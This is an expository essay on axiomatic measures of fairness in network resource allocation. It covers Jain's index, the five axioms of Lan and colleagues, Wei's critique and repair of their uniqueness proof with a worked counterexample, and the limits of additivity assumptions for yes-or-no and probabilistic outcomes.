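Network engineers need to measure fairness when users share limited capacity. Lan's encyclopedia article *Fairness* (2019) compares giving three users 1, 2 and 3 units with giving them 1, 10 and 100. Dividing the smallest amount by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01, which makes the first allocation 33 times as fair. Jain's index, (Σx)²/(nΣx²), gives 0.86 and 0.41, which makes it only about twice as fair.

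In *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010) proposed five axioms and constructed a family of measures that satisfy them, including Jain's index and entropy. Lan's later list consists of continuity, homogeneity, saturation, partition and starvation. Saturation means that when many users have equal amounts, adding one more with the same amount hardly changes fairness. Starvation means that an equal split between two users is fairer than giving one of them everything.

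Homogeneity here, in its basic form, means that multiplying every amount by the same number leaves fairness unchanged. Earlier, the word meant that people in matching situations judge alike (in Masrour and colleagues' axioms) or that doubling all incomes doubles the index (for deprivation). Because scale doesn't affect fairness here, an allocation can be perfectly fair while wasting most of the capacity.

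The partition axiom concerns allocations x and y that one divides into two blocks, such that each block has the same total in x as in y. It requires f(x)/f(y) to be a weighted mean, in a generalised sense, of the corresponding ratios for the two blocks. Lan states that the five axioms generate a unique family of measures. But Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, argues that the proof fails, for two reasons:

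- It contains an algebraic error, which equates K to the power −ρr with K to the power −r/ρ. Except in special cases, these are equal only if ρ² = 1.
- It uses weights that depend on the blocks' totals raised to a power, whereas the axiom says only that some suitable weights exist for each comparison.

Adding those weights to the axiom would not fix the proof, because the measures the proof is supposed to single out would then violate the axiom. Wei proves this for a range of measures. One example is f(x) = 1/Σp², where p is each user's share of the total. This is Jain's index multiplied by the number of users. In both comparisons below, every block sums to 1.

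| Blocks of x | Blocks of y | Ratios for the blocks | f(x)/f(y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1) and (1) | (½, ½) and (1) | ½ and 1 | 2/2.67 = 0.75 |
| (½, ½) and (1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (1) | ½ and 1 | 2.67/3.2 = 0.83 |

Both rows have the same totals and the same ratios for the blocks. If the weights depended only on the totals, f(x)/f(y) would also be the same in both rows, but it differs. The weights must therefore depend on how each block is divided among its users.

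Wei's counterexample is correct, but it does not show that some other measure satisfies the original axioms, so the uniqueness claim may still be true even though the original proof does not establish it. To repair the theorem, Wei adds an anonymity axiom and lets the weights depend on everything in y. The new proof derives the weights instead of assuming them. For the measure above, a block's weight is its share of the sum of the squared amounts in y, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 in the top row and 1/5 and 4/5 in the bottom row.

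The objection applies to the version of the axiom that compares ratios, but the 2010 paper uses a recursive version, in which the fairness of an allocation equals the fairness of the split between blocks multiplied by a mean of the fairness within them. The measure 1/Σp² satisfies that version with weights that depend only on the totals. For the blocks (½, ½) and (1), the fairness of the split between blocks is 2, and the fairness within them is 2 and 1 respectively. The harmonic mean of 2 and 1 is 1.33, and 2 × 1.33 = 2.67, as in the table.

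### Outcomes that one can add and compare

All these systems assume graded outcomes that can be added and compared across people. Additive decomposability adds up the deprivation that different people cause. The transfer principle moves a fixed amount of benefit from one person to another, which makes sense only if a unit of benefit means the same for both. Masrour and colleagues' axioms require much less, using only the order of outcomes and judgements, such as whether a neighbour did better or whether a decision seems less fair.

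Additivity cannot hold for yes-or-no judgements. If one accepted friend is enough to make a person object, two would have to produce twice as much objection, which a judgement of "fair" or "unfair" cannot express. One could replace the sum with a maximum, so that a person objects to the success of a group only if she would object to the success of some part of it. If she also objects when one comparable neighbour gets in and is content when none does, the function with a cut-off at zero follows. But the new axiom excludes anyone who tolerates one friend's success and objects when two succeed, and such a person does not seem unreasonable.

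The economists' axioms apply more naturally when decisions are scores or probabilities, but they still need justification. Translation invariance implies that the gap between a 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a loan is as bad as the gap between 80 and 90 per cent. An applicant with a 10 per cent chance might disagree, since the other person's chance is twice hers. The assumption is harder to defend for review ratings, because the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 7 to 8.
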